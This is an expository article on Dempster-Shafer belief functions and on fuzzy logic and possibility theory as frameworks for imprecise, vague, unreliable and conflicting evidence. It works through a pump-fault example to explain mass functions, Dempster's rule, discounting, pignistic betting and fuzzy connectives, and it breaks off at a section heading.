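# Dempster-Shafer theory and fuzzy logic as frameworks for unreliable and conflicting evidence

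## Imprecise, vague, unreliable and conflicting evidence

Dempster-Shafer theory and fuzzy logic are mathematical frameworks for reasoning with uncertain or imprecise information. Dempster-Shafer theory, also known as evidence theory or the theory of belief functions, measures how strongly a body of evidence supports an answer, and it lets evidence support a group of answers without favouring any one of them. Fuzzy logic deals with statements such as "the water is hot", which can be true to a degree. Possibility theory grew out of fuzzy logic and uses the same kind of degrees to express the uncertainty that remains after a person hears a vague statement. Engineers and computer scientists have applied these theories to medical diagnosis and to merging sensor readings, where probability theory is the standard tool.

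Lotfi Zadeh (1965) introduced fuzzy sets in *Fuzzy Sets* to represent classes without sharp boundaries, such as "tall men", by letting objects belong to them to a degree. Two years later, Arthur Dempster (1967) developed upper and lower probabilities and a rule for combining sources of information while working on a problem in statistical inference, in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. Glenn Shafer studied Dempster's articles as a doctoral student in 1971. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls wanting to reserve the word "probability" for objective chances and build a separate theory of subjective belief on Dempster's calculus. He published this theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Zadeh (1978) then introduced possibility theory in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, which uses degrees of membership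 in a fuzzy set to measure how possible each value is, given a vague statement.

### Four defects

A pump has stopped. An engineer knows that exactly one of three parts has failed, the valve (V), the seal (S) or the bearing (B), and wants to know which. The information the engineer receives can be defective in four ways.

Evidence can be imprecise, as when a monitoring sensor signals "valve or seal", which fits two answers. Smets (1999), in *Theories of Uncertainty*, calls data imprecise when several possible states of the world satisfy them, and stresses that a person can be certain of an imprecise statement, for example that John has at least two children, without knowing the exact number. Imprecision also depends on the question. "Valve or seal" is precise enough for an engineer who stocks a single repair kit for both.

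Evidence can be vague. A mechanic who stood next to a pump reports "a low-pitched noise", but no exact frequency marks where low pitch ends. Terminology varies. Smets, following Zadeh, calls ambiguous statements ("at 4:00 or 5:00") vague and statements without sharp boundaries ("at about 5:00") fuzzy. Strass (2025), in the lecture slides *Uncertainty*, calls "Ian is tall" vague, which is the more common usage.

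Evidence can be unreliable, as when a sensor is right only 80% of the time. Unreliability comes from the source, so even a precise message can be unreliable.

Evidence can also conflict with other evidence. The sensor points to the valve or the seal, while a low-pitched noise is typical of a failing bearing. The engineer can see the conflict only by comparing the two reports. Smets calls data inconsistent when no possible state of the world satisfies all of them. He does not discuss the subject further, although users of these theories have argued about it more than any other.

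### Mass, belief and plausibility

The set of possible answers {V, S, B} is the frame, written Θ. The theory assumes that exactly one of them is true. Shafer warns that the frame must be detailed enough to distinguish the possibilities that the evidence bears on. If the clues in a burglary suggest an inside job, for example, the frame has to distinguish insiders from outsiders. Similarly, no calculation on {V, S, B} can show that the motor was at fault, because the motor is not among the answers. A proposition is any subset of the frame, so "valve or bearing" is the set {V, B}.

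In *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets*, Denœux (2020) starts from the simplest case, a fully trustworthy source from which we learn only that the answer lies in some set F. A proposition A is possible if F and A share at least one answer, and certain if F lies inside A. Both are yes-or-no judgements, without degrees. If the sensor were infallible, F would be {V, S}. It would be certain that the valve or the seal had failed, possible but not certain that the valve had, and impossible that the bearing had. Dempster-Shafer theory extends this scheme to cases where we are unsure which set F the evidence supports, and possibility theory extends it to cases where F is a fuzzy set, to which answers can belong by degrees.

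To handle the unreliable sensor, suppose that it works properly with probability 0.8. If it works, the answer lies in {V, S}. If it does not, its signal carries no information, and the answer can lie anywhere in Θ. A mass function m records this. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each subset of the frame, with nothing on the empty set and a total of 1:

m({V, S}) = 0.8  m(Θ) = 0.2

The mass on a set supports that set and no smaller part of it. None of the 0.8 belongs to the valve in particular.

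The phrase "right 80% of the time" is ambiguous. If it meant that the signal is false in the other 20% of cases, the 0.2 would belong on {B}, because the bearing is the only part left when "valve or seal" is false. Putting the 0.2 on the whole frame treats a faulty sensor as uninformative, so its signal might still be correct by luck. Shafer finds the same pattern in Bishop George Hooper's seventeenth-century rules for weighing testimony, where a witness justifies a belief p in a proposition and leaves the remaining 1 − p uncommitted.

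Two quantities follow from the masses. The belief in a proposition A is the total mass on sets that imply it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that are compatible with it:

Bel(A) = sum of m(F) over all sets F contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(F) over all sets F that share an answer with A

Each determines the other, since Bel(A) = 1 − Pl(not A). For the sensor's signal they come to:

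| Proposition | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Valve or seal {V, S} | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |
| Valve {V} | 0 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |
| Bearing {B} | 0 | 0.2 |
| Valve or bearing {V, B} | 0 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |

A failed valve and a failed bearing both have belief 0. All the evidence is compatible with a failed valve, but none of it points specifically to the valve, so the gap between belief and plausibility is as wide as possible. There is evidence against a failed bearing, and its plausibility is above zero only because the sensor may have been faulty. A belief of 0 is therefore not the same as disbelief. Strass gives the example of a friend, reliable in 60% of such cases, who is sure that it will snow in Dresden on New Year's Day. The belief in snow is 0.6 and the belief in no snow is 0, because the friend's word gives no reason to expect a day without snow. If 0.6 were a probability, the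 probability of no snow would be 0.4.

### Membership, possibility and necessity

The mechanic's report needs a different treatment because the word "low-pitched" is vague. A fuzzy set represents such a word by a function that gives each object a membership degree from 0 to 1, according to how well the object fits. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested degrees of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a description precise, though subjective.

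Suppose that in this type of pump a failed bearing hums at about 100 hertz, a failed seal at 400 and a failed valve at 1,000, and that the mechanic would rate these pitches as "low" to the degrees 1, 0.4 and 0.1. The engineer did not hear the noise and has to infer the fault from the word "low" alone.

An age of 28 fits the term "young" to a degree of about 0.7. Zadeh proposed in 1978 that if all one knows is that John is young, the possibility that he is 28 is also 0.7. The same number then measures both how well a known age fits the word and how possible that age is when only the word is known. Zadeh offered this as a postulate and conceded that people's intuitions about possibilities are not very reliable, so it would take considerable empirical work to learn how people actually combine them.

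Applied to the pump, the postulate turns the mechanic's three membership degrees into a possibility distribution π over the faults:

π(V) = 0.1  π(S) = 0.4  π(B) = 1

The possibility of a proposition is that of its most possible member. Its necessity is one minus the possibility of the opposite:

Π(A) = the largest π(θ) among the answers θ in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

For the bearing, Π(B) = 1. The opposite of "bearing" is "valve or seal", whose possibility is the larger of 0.1 and 0.4, so N(B) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Given the mechanic's word, a bearing failure is fully possible and certain to degree 0.6. The seal has possibility 0.4 and necessity 0. "Seal or bearing" has necessity 0.9, because the only alternative is the valve, whose possibility is 0.1.

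A possibility of 1 means only that nothing in the information counts against an answer, not that the answer is nearly certain. Several answers can have a possibility of 1 at once, and possibilities need not sum to 1; the mechanic's add up to 1.5. Zadeh illustrates the difference from probability with Hans, who can easily eat three eggs for breakfast but seldom does, so the possibility of three eggs is 1 while the probability might be 0.1. The necessity of an answer measures how strongly the information supports it.

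The two theories also differ in how much the size of their numbers matters. Smets points out that a calculation using only maximum and minimum depends on the order of the degrees, not their size, so a change of scale does not affect its conclusions. It matters little whether the mechanic gives the seal 0.4 or 0.3, as long as it ranks between the valve and the bearing. Calculations with belief functions add and multiply the numbers, so the size of the sensor's 0.8 has to be meaningful.

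### Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

The mechanic's 0.4 has now had two meanings, a degree of truth and a degree of belief, and much of the argument about fuzzy logic comes from confusing them. Suppose an instrument measures the noise at exactly 400 hertz. "The noise is low-pitched" is then true to degree 0.4, and no further measurement will change that, because its pitch is already known exactly. "The seal has failed", however, is either true or false, and the engineer does not know which but could find out by opening the pump. A number attached to that statement expresses a degree of belief, in the broad sense that covers probability, belief functions and possibility.

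Degrees of truth and degrees of belief combine differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains that fuzzy logic is truth-functional, meaning that the degree of truth of a compound statement is determined by those of its components. If "the noise is low-pitched" holds to degree 0.4 and "the casing is hot" to degree 0.7, a fuzzy logician who uses the minimum for "and" assigns the conjunction 0.4. Degrees of belief are not truth-functional. *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* (Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, 2021) gives the example of the statement that the sun will shine at noon tomorrow and it will rain at midnight. Its probability depends on how the two events are related, which cannot be determined from their separate probabilities.

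The pump example shows the same for belief functions. Given the sensor's signal, the valve, the seal and the bearing each have belief 0, but "valve or seal" has belief 0.8 and "valve or bearing" has belief 0. The belief in a compound therefore cannot be a function of the separate beliefs in its two parts, because identical inputs give different results.

Possibility theory is a partial exception, which has misled people. The possibility of "A or B" is always the larger of the possibilities of A and B, but those two values don't generally determine the possibility of "A and B". In the mechanic's report, "seal" has possibility 0.4 and "valve or bearing" has possibility 1. They can't both be true, so the possibility of both together is 0. "Valve or seal" and "seal or bearing" also have possibilities 0.4 and 1, but both are true if the seal has failed, so the possibility of both together is 0.4.

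*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* contends that any scheme that computes beliefs as though they were degrees of truth at worst collapses into plain true and false and at best expresses very little. In one version of the collapse, the belief that the seal has failed is x, the belief that it has not failed is 1 − x, and "and" takes the minimum. The belief that the seal both has and has not failed is then the smaller of x and 1 − x. A contradiction deserves no belief, so this number must be 0, and x can only be 0 or 1. With degrees of truth, the minimum need not be 0, because a 400-hertz noise can be somewhat low-pitched and somewhat not.

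The term "fuzzy logic" is ambiguous. Paris (1997), in *A semantics for Fuzzy Logic*, noted that it is used in at least two ways, and that in one of them the "truth values" stand for measures of belief that are simply assumed to be truth-functional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a wide sense, common in engineering, that covers almost any systematic use of degrees, from a narrow sense, which is a branch of mathematical logic. In the narrow sense, fuzzy logic computes with degrees of truth and has no account of incomplete information. It can grade how low a noise is, but it cannot represent the fact that the sensor fails one time in five. Possibility theory does deal with incomplete information, so it is the proper counterpart to Dempster-Shafer theory. Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, place it at the crossroads of fuzzy sets, probability and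 nonmonotonic reasoning (reasoning in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions).

Whether two reports conflict also depends on which kind of degree they express. If one mechanic calls a 400-hertz noise low and another calls it fairly high, both can be right to a degree and there is little to resolve. The sensor and the mechanic by the pump do conflict, because exactly one part has failed. The sensor's signal gives a bearing failure a plausibility of only 0.2, while the mechanic's report gives it a necessity of 0.6. Merging the two reports requires a way to handle this contradiction. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine mass functions, discards the conflicting mass and rescales the rest.

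## The case for belief functions

After Dempster, the theory's chief advocates were Shafer, Denœux, and Philippe Smets, a Belgian physician who turned to statistics. They disagree about what a degree of belief is, but they agree that evidence often supports a group of answers without dividing its support among them, and that having no evidence about a question is different from thinking its answers equally likely.

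### Ignorance and even odds

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, illustrates both points with a murder case. A witness testifies that the killer is a man, and an investigator trusts the testimony to degree 0.7. Beforehand the investigator had no more reason to suspect a man than a woman. A standard probability calculation turns that lack of a reason into even odds. If the witness is reliable, the killer is certainly a man, and if not, the chance is still one half:

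1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85

Smets sets the belief that the killer is male at 0.7 and leaves the other 0.3 on the whole frame. Splitting that 0.3 evenly between male and female would add 0.15, but the testimony does not support the addition. Smets would accept it only if the killer had been drawn at random from a population that was half male, which is not how murders happen.

Suppose the only male suspects are Phil and Tom. The 0.7 now supports "Phil or Tom", and none of it is assigned to either man individually. If the investigator learns that Phil is innocent, the whole 0.7 transfers to Tom. Smets named his version of the theory, the transferable belief model, after this transfer.

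Smets also argues for representing total ignorance by a mass of 1 on the whole frame, which gives every smaller set a belief of 0. Three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C, each carry a proposition. Exactly one proposition is true, and we have seen only the labels. By symmetry, A, B and C deserve equal belief. Smets adds that "A or B" deserves the same belief as C, because we have no more reason to believe one than the other. No probability function can meet both conditions, because "A or B" would have twice the probability of A. A belief function can, if all these beliefs are 0. The second condition is the weak point. A probabilist will reply that "A or B" covers two of the three sheets and therefore deserves more belief, and anyone who thinks of belief as odds can reject Smets's premise.

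Shafer makes a more modest case in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*. He wants belief functions for situations where nobody can construct a convincing probability, often because there is no good class of similar cases to count. Where both are available, he does not prefer belief functions to probabilities. A homeowner might be able to guess the burglary rate in Los Angeles, but that rate is little help in judging whether a burglar is in a particular house on a sunny afternoon.

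### From interpretations to sets of answers

Dempster's construction deals with a person who has probabilities for one question and needs the answer to another. The engineer has probabilities for "is the sensor working?" and wants to know which part of the pump has failed. Let Ω be the set of possible interpretations of the evidence, here "working" and "faulty", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A mapping Γ links each interpretation to the set of answers that remain open if that interpretation is correct:

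Γ(working) = {V, S}  Γ(faulty) = {V, S, B}

The mass on a set A is the total probability of the interpretations that lead to exactly that set:

m(A) = P({ω : Γ(ω) = A})

For the sensor, this gives masses of 0.8 and 0.2. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, describes the mass on a set as the probability of knowing only that the answer lies in that set. The belief in a proposition is then the probability that the evidence, correctly interpreted, implies the proposition. The probabilities concern the sensor, and none are assigned to the valve, the seal or the bearing.

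Most evidence does not come with a known failure rate, so Shafer needed a way to put numbers on it. Bayesians, who express beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, have long compared their beliefs to games of chance. For example, a Bayesian might be as confident of rain as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. Shafer proposed a different scale, based on examples in which chance determines what the evidence means.

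In the simplest case on his scale, Shafer imagines that a witness named Betty tells him a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, 90% of witnesses like Betty have been reliable, so he believes her to degree 0.9. The earlier witnesses said nothing about trees, so the 90% measures only how often such witnesses are reliable. It bears on the tree only because of what Betty happened to say on this occasion.

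Randomly coded messages extend the scale to evidence with more than two interpretations. Betty knows the true answer and picks a set that contains it. She gives the set to Sally, who draws a code at random from a list, encodes the message and sends it. We know the list and the chance of each code, but not which code Sally drew, so we decode the message with every code on the list. Suppose the codes with chances 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 turn it into "valve or seal", "seal" and "one of the three parts", respectively. Then those chances are the masses of the three sets, and the belief in a failed seal is 0.3. To weigh actual evidence, such as a vivid memory or a well-kept ledger, we ask which coded message would be equally convincing.

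Another interpretation treats belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on an unknown probability. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, notes that every belief function defines a set of probability distributions, those that give each proposition a probability at least as high as its belief, and that some authors therefore see the theory as a branch of robust statistics. Shafer and Smets accept the mathematics but reject this interpretation. Shafer argues that these distributions have no meaning when the evidence is a one-off statement like Betty's, because there is no true frequency for them to bound. Smets points out that the two interpretations give different results as soon as new information arrives.

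The two readings can give very different results in the murder case. Suppose the suspects are Phil, Tom and one woman, the testimony puts mass 0.7 on "Phil or Tom" and 0.3 on the whole frame, and Phil is then ruled out. Under the transfer of mass, the 0.7 moves to Tom, so the belief in his guilt is 0.7. On the other reading, 0.7 is only a lower bound on the combined probability of Phil and Tom. If Phil had all of that probability and Tom none, Tom's probability is now 0. If Tom had some and the woman none, it is now 1. Tom's probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and the testimony gives no information about him.

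Smets thinks the name "Dempster-Shafer theory" has caused much of the confusion, since it covers at least five models with different interpretations. In his own model, degrees of belief express strength of opinion and don't depend on an underlying probability. Denœux stays closer to Dempster and starts from probabilities over interpretations of the evidence.

### Deriving Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule follows from the construction. Suppose a second sensor signals "seal or bearing" and works with probability 0.6. Its masses are 0.6 on {S, B} and 0.4 on Θ. Each sensor may be working or faulty, which gives four combinations. If the sensors fail independently, each combination's probability is the product of the separate probabilities. If a combination holds, the answer must lie in both sets it implies, and so in their intersection.

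| | Second sensor works (0.6): {S, B} | Second sensor faulty (0.4): Θ |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor works (0.8): {V, S} | {S}: 0.48 | {V, S}: 0.32 |
| First sensor faulty (0.2): Θ | {S, B}: 0.12 | Θ: 0.08 |

Belief in a failed seal is 0 given either sensor alone but 0.48 given both, because the seal is the only part that fits both signals. Belief in a failed valve is still 0, and its plausibility has dropped from 1 to 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.4.

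Now replace the second sensor with one that signals "bearing" and works with probability 0.5:

| | Second sensor works (0.5): {B} | Second sensor faulty (0.5): Θ |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor works (0.8): {V, S} | contradiction: 0.4 | {V, S}: 0.4 |
| First sensor faulty (0.2): Θ | {B}: 0.1 | Θ: 0.1 |

Exactly one part has failed, so the two sensors cannot both be working. The engineer rules out that combination and conditions on the other three, which have a total probability of 0.6. Dividing each of their probabilities by 0.6 gives about 0.67 on {V, S}, 0.17 on {B} and 0.17 on Θ.

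In general, for every non-empty set A:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = [sum of m₁(F) × m₂(G) over all pairs with F ∩ G = A] / (1 − κ)

κ = sum of m₁(F) × m₂(G) over all pairs with F ∩ G = ∅

The degree of conflict, κ, is 0.4 here. If it reaches 1, every combination is contradictory and the rule gives no result. Smets omits the division by 1 − κ and leaves κ on the empty set as a record of the conflict.

Conditioning on the sensors' disagreement also lowers the engineer's trust in both of them, especially the less reliable one. The probability that the first sensor is working falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and the probability that the second is working falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

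Dempster's rule contains ordinary Bayesian updating as a special case. Suppose the maintenance log gives real frequencies for this type of pump: 0.2 for the valve, 0.3 for the seal and 0.5 for the bearing. Denœux states that combining such probabilities with any mass function yields new probabilities, each proportional to the old probability times the answer's plausibility. The first sensor gives the three parts plausibilities of 1, 1 and 0.2. The products are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Bayes's theorem gives the same figures if the plausibilities are used as likelihoods. A user with good frequencies therefore loses nothing by using belief functions.

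### Distinct and reliable sources

The multiplication step requires independent sources, because otherwise the same evidence can be counted twice. In his 1976 book, Shafer asked for "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Smets also uses the word "distinct" but calls the concept ill-defined. If the engineer mistakes one reading of the first sensor for two separate readings, the belief in "valve or seal" rises from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 without any new evidence. In practice the overlap is often harder to see. Smets describes two investigators, one who has heard witnesses 1 and 2 and another who has heard witnesses 2 and 3. Merging their conclusions by Dempster's rule counts witness 2 twice. Two sensors on the same power supply raise a similar problem, since a single fault can disable both.

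Critics objected that Shafer offered only intuition for judging distinctness. Teddy Seidenfeld replied that the Bayesian theory at least has machinery for deciding whether data are independent. Shafer thought this misread Bayesian practice. A Bayesian who conditions on a new fact also judges, without proof, that how the fact came to light has no bearing on the uncertainties in question. Users must still judge when to apply the machinery. This fairly answers the charge that only belief functions need such judgements, but engineers still have no test for whether two sensors are distinct.

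Independence also covers how the sources come to send their messages. In the story of the coded messages, some codes may decode the message into nonsense, and we drop those codes and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Shafer allows this only if Betty has not chosen her message in a systematically misleading way. The simplest guarantee is that she knows nothing about Sally's codes.

The puzzle of the three prisoners shows what happens without such a guarantee. Art, Bob and Carl are equally likely to be the one prisoner executed. A guard who may not reveal Art's fate agrees to name one man who will go free, and names Carl. If Art combines his one-third probabilities with a mass of 1 on {Art, Bob}, Dempster's rule raises his chance of dying to one half. Naming Bob would have had the same effect, so Art could have predicted the increase before the guard answered. Neither Dempster's rule nor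 Bayesian conditioning is legitimate here, because the guard always picks a set that contains Art.

The intersection step requires reliable sources, by which Denœux means that if a given pair of interpretations holds, the answer certainly lies in both sets. A sensor that may be broken meets this condition, because "broken" is one of its interpretations and leads to the whole frame, but a sensor that gives a false signal while working does not. If we trust only that at least one of the sources is right, we should take unions of the sets, which creates no contradictions but gives much vaguer conclusions.

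### Discounting

A source may deliver a mass function of its own, and the person who receives it may not fully trust the source. Shafer's remedy is discounting. Let α, the discount rate, run from 0 for full trust to 1 for none:

m′(A) = (1 − α) × m(A) for every set A other than Θ

m′(Θ) = (1 − α) × m(Θ) + α

Discounting leaves every set the same fraction of its mass and moves the rest to the whole frame. Shafer introduced the operation on intuitive grounds, and Smets later derived it from a model of the source, as Mercier, Quost and Denœux explain in *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (2006). If the source is reliable, we adopt its mass function as our own. If it is not, we treat its report as irrelevant and put all our mass on the frame. Weighting the reliable case by 1 − α and the unreliable case by α gives the formula. For example, the first pump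 sensor's masses of 0.8 and 0.2 result from discounting an infallible report of "valve or seal" at a rate of 0.2.

Mercier and colleagues give the example of an aerial sensor that assigns a mass of 0.5 each to airplane and rocket. Discounting the sensor at a rate of 0.4 reduces each mass to 0.3 and moves the remaining 0.4 to the whole frame of airplane, helicopter and rocket. This raises the plausibility of helicopter from 0 to 0.4.

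In the pump case, discounting the "bearing" sensor at the same rate of 0.4 reduces its mass on {B} from 0.5 to 0.3 and the conflict between the sensors, κ, from 0.4 to 0.24. Dempster's rule then assigns a mass of about 0.74 to {V, S}, 0.08 to {B} and 0.18 to the frame.

A single rate is often too crude, because a source can be good at recognising some things and poor at others. Mercier and colleagues therefore let the rate depend on the true answer. Suppose the aerial sensor is fully reliable unless the target is an airplane, in which case the rate is 0.4. A mass on "rocket" might then come from an airplane that the sensor failed to recognise, so 40% of it moves to "airplane or rocket". The mass on "airplane" stays at 0.5, leaving 0.3 on "rocket" and 0.2 on the pair, and the helicopter stays excluded. Mercier and colleagues also give a method for learning the rates from data.

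*Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms* (Pichon, Mercier and colleagues, 2015) describes discounting as central to the theory's applications in classification and information fusion. It also notes that discounting suits a source that may be irrelevant, such as a mercury thermometer outside its range of −38 to 356 °C. A lying source or a biased sensor calls for a different correction, because if a source known to lie reports "valve or seal", that is good evidence for the bearing.

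### Belief and betting

Belief functions do not by themselves tell the engineer which part to open first. Smets accepts the usual argument that a rational person who has to act needs a probability for each outcome, in order to choose the action with the highest expected benefit. He denies that these probabilities are the person's beliefs. His model has two levels. At the credal level (from *credo*, I believe) a person holds and combines beliefs as belief functions. At the pignistic level (from *pignus*, a wager) the person turns them into probabilities, and does so only when a decision is due. The pignistic probability shares each mass equally among the members of its set:

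BetP(θ) = sum of m(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain θ

Here |A| is the number of answers in A, and the formula assumes that no mass is left on the empty set. For the two sensors that agreed on the seal, the seal gets all of the 0.48, half of the 0.32, half of the 0.12 and a third of the 0.08, for a total of 0.727. The valve gets 0.187 and the bearing 0.087, so the engineer opens the seal first, other things being equal. For the two sensors that gave conflicting readings, the valve and the seal get 0.389 each and the bearing 0.222.

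Smets defends equal sharing with an example. Two friends toss a coin, and the winner will visit you tonight. You have some beliefs about what each friend likes to drink, but you can buy only one drink. You could convert your beliefs about each friend into pignistic probabilities and average those, or average your beliefs first and convert the result. Smets thinks both methods should give the same probabilities. He adds two mild conditions, that relabelling the answers changes nothing and that impossible answers get probability 0, and proves that only equal sharing satisfies all three.

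Equal sharing seems to bring back the even odds that Smets rejected in the murder case. Smets replies that these odds appear only when someone has to bet, and that they depend on how the options are divided. Suppose a guard in a power plant sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in one of two states, and the second that circuit D is in one of three. Knowing nothing else, the guard would bet on state C1 at 1/2 and on state D1 at 1/3. The next page explains that C1 occurs exactly when D1 does. A Bayesian guard must now revise at least one of the two probabilities, with no basis for choosing which. A guard who follows Smets already believes C1 and D1 equally, to degree 0, and doesn't need to revise either belief.

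But if the guard were willing to bet on both circuits at once, an opponent could buy a ticket on D1 for 1/3, sell one on C1 for 1/2 and keep the difference whatever happened. Smets's defence therefore depends on requiring the bettor to settle on a single set of options before working out any probabilities.

Shafer saw no reason why a person should name a single price at which to both buy and sell a bet, the assumption that the usual argument for probabilities starts from. In 1982 he wrote a paper proposing to score actions by the goals they achieve, but it stayed unpublished for more than thirty years and he never returned to the subject.

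### The cost of using sets

A frame with n answers has 2ⁿ subsets, and any of them can carry mass. The pump's frame has 8 subsets. A frame with 20 possible faults would have more than a million, and combining two mass functions that used them all would take about a trillion multiplications. A probability distribution over the 20 faults needs only 20 numbers.

Simple evidence takes far less computation to combine. If two sensors each put mass on only one set and the frame, combining them takes four multiplications, however many possible answers there are. But each further sensor can double the number of sets with mass, so the saving shrinks as sensors are added. Denœux gives two shortcuts for the multiplication. One uses commonality, the total mass on the sets that contain a given set. Apart from the rescaling, Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities, so each subset needs one multiplication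 instead of a sum over pairs of sets.

The other keeps only the plausibilities of the single answers, which multiply in the same way. In the example of the conflicting sensors, the plausibilities of the valve, seal and bearing are 1, 1 and 0.2 from the first sensor and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from the second. Their products, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, rank the valve and the seal above the bearing. This takes n multiplications, but it loses the beliefs in larger sets such as "valve or seal".

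Structure in the problem helps too. In 1985 Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe at Stanford published an approximate version of Dempster's rule for hypotheses arranged in a tree, with broad categories branching into narrower ones. Shafer realised the approximation was unnecessary and worked out an exact method with a student, Roger Logan. He and Prakash Shenoy then generalised it into a method that splits a large problem into small overlapping groups of variables, combines the evidence within each group, and passes on only what concerns the variables that neighbouring groups share. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and a leading critic of belief functions, was developing a scheme for Bayesian networks that turned out to be a special case of this method.

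Simulation can also estimate belief, an option Shafer discussed with Nic Wilson. The computer draws a random state for each source, intersects the resulting sets and discards the draw if the intersection is empty. The share of the remaining draws that imply a proposition estimates the belief in it. For the clashing pump sensors, the computer discards 40% of the draws, and this share grows with the conflict.

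### Shafer's later view

Around 1979 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked Shafer whether belief functions described how people reason or prescribed how they should. Shafer answered that they did neither. He said that his theory and the Bayesian one were both ways of calculating with evidence, and that either might or might not produce a persuasive result in a given problem. He later compared belief functions to one medicine among many in a pharmacy, which an analyst might prescribe and which might still fail. His favourite application was to his house in Kansas, which earlier owners had built in stages. He wanted to know which of two rooms was the original building, so he gathered hints from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbours, and analysed them with both theories.

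Shafer also partly gave up his original aim of keeping belief separate from probability. The comparison of evidence with coded messages brought him back towards Dempster, because on that view a degree of belief is a probability about the meaning of the evidence that we continue to believe after the evidence has arrived. By the late 1980s he felt he was repeating himself and moved on to other work.

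The theory's popularity surprised Shafer. In *Foreword*, a preface to a 1994 collection, he wrote that Dempster's work already held all the basic ideas and that his own most influential contributions were simplifications. He had come to think that managing uncertainty in artificial intelligence meant choosing between formalisms case by case. He placed belief functions between probability, which in his view still had the stronger claim as an account of how people ought to reason, and fuzzy reasoning, which he said had been "remarkably successful in applications".

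## The case for fuzzy logic and possibility theory

A mass function distributes support among sets with sharp boundaries, such as {V, S}. The mechanic's term "low-pitched" has no sharp boundary, and Zadeh thought that much of what people know lacks one too. In a 2011 interview in Mathware & Soft Computing Magazine, he described fuzzy logic as largely a matter of "computing with words". He said that people constantly make decisions using information expressed in ordinary language, and he found neither expected utility theory nor its psychological rivals a satisfactory account of how they do it.

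A tailor who has measured a customer at 178 centimetres may still be unsure whether the customer counts as tall, whereas someone told only that the customer is tall is unsure of the height. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, two computer scientists in Toulouse, did most of the work of developing Zadeh's 1978 paper into a full theory of what the second person can conclude.

### What a membership degree measures

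Zadeh called membership degrees subjective, which leaves open what a number like 0.7 means. It can be read as the result of an opinion poll. Suppose 100 people each name the oldest age that counts as young. Thirty say 25, forty say 30 and thirty say 35. Seventy of them would count a 28-year-old as young, so 28 fits "young" to degree 0.7. An age of 33 fits to degree 0.3, and any age up to 25 fits fully.

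In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, Dubois and Prade (1988) used this construction against Peter Cheeseman's argument that artificial intelligence needed no theory of uncertainty except probability. Cheeseman defined vagueness as uncertainty about meaning, which a probability distribution over the possible meanings can represent. Dubois and Prade accepted the definition and showed that it leads to fuzzy sets. Each person's interval is a possible meaning of "young", and the membership degree of an age is the total probability of the intervals that contain it.

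The match is exact only if the intervals are nested, as they are here because they all start at birth. Intervals for "middle-aged" can overlap without either containing the other, especially if they come from different people. Dubois and Prade conceded this and offered a nested approximation, which they considered very good as long as some age lies in everyone's interval.

### Minimum, product, maximum and one minus

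Zadeh's standard choices for combining degrees are the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and one minus the degree for "not". He also proposed the product for "and". Suppose again that "the casing is hot" is true to degree 0.7 and "the noise is low-pitched" to degree 0.4. Three common pairs of connectives give:

| "And" | Hot and low-pitched | "Or" | Hot or low-pitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, y) | 0.4 | max(x, y) | 0.7 |
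| xy | 0.28 | x + y − xy | 0.82 |
| max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.1 | min(1, x + y) | 1 |

In each row the "or" follows from the "and", because "hot or low-pitched" means the same as "not both not hot and not low-pitched". Logicians call the functions in the first column t-norms. The order and grouping of the statements don't affect a t-norm's result. The result never falls when one of the degrees rises, and combining a statement of degree x with a wholly true one gives x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every other continuous t-norm can be pieced together from these three. The three differ when a statement is repeated. Joining the 0.4 statement to itself gives 0.4 with the minimum, 0.16 with the product and 0 with the third function. The last two suit the intuition that using a partly true premise twice should lower the conclusion's degree of truth more than using it once.

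Because fuzzy logic is truth-functional, all three functions take only 0.7 and 0.4 as inputs, whether or not hot casings and low noises tend to occur together. A rule with ten conditions therefore needs only ten degrees of truth, whereas a full probability distribution over ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,023 numbers.

The Encyclopedia describes a voting model that justifies ignoring the connection between two statements. Suppose 100 mechanics judge the pump, and the degree of a statement is the share who accept it. Seventy accept that the casing is hot and forty that the noise is low-pitched. In general, between ten and forty of them could accept both. But if each mechanic has a fixed level of scepticism, the seventy least sceptical accept the heat and the forty least sceptical accept the pitch. The forty are then among the seventy, so exactly forty accept both statements and seventy accept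 at least one, which are the minimum and maximum of the two original counts. The argument fails for mechanics who are strict about heat and lenient about pitch, as real ones may well be.

Truth-functionality suits only vague statements, not sharp ones whose truth is uncertain. Dubois and Prade (1994) used this distinction in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* to reply to Charles Elkan, who claimed to have shown that fuzzy logic is trivial.

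### Two rules that pull apart

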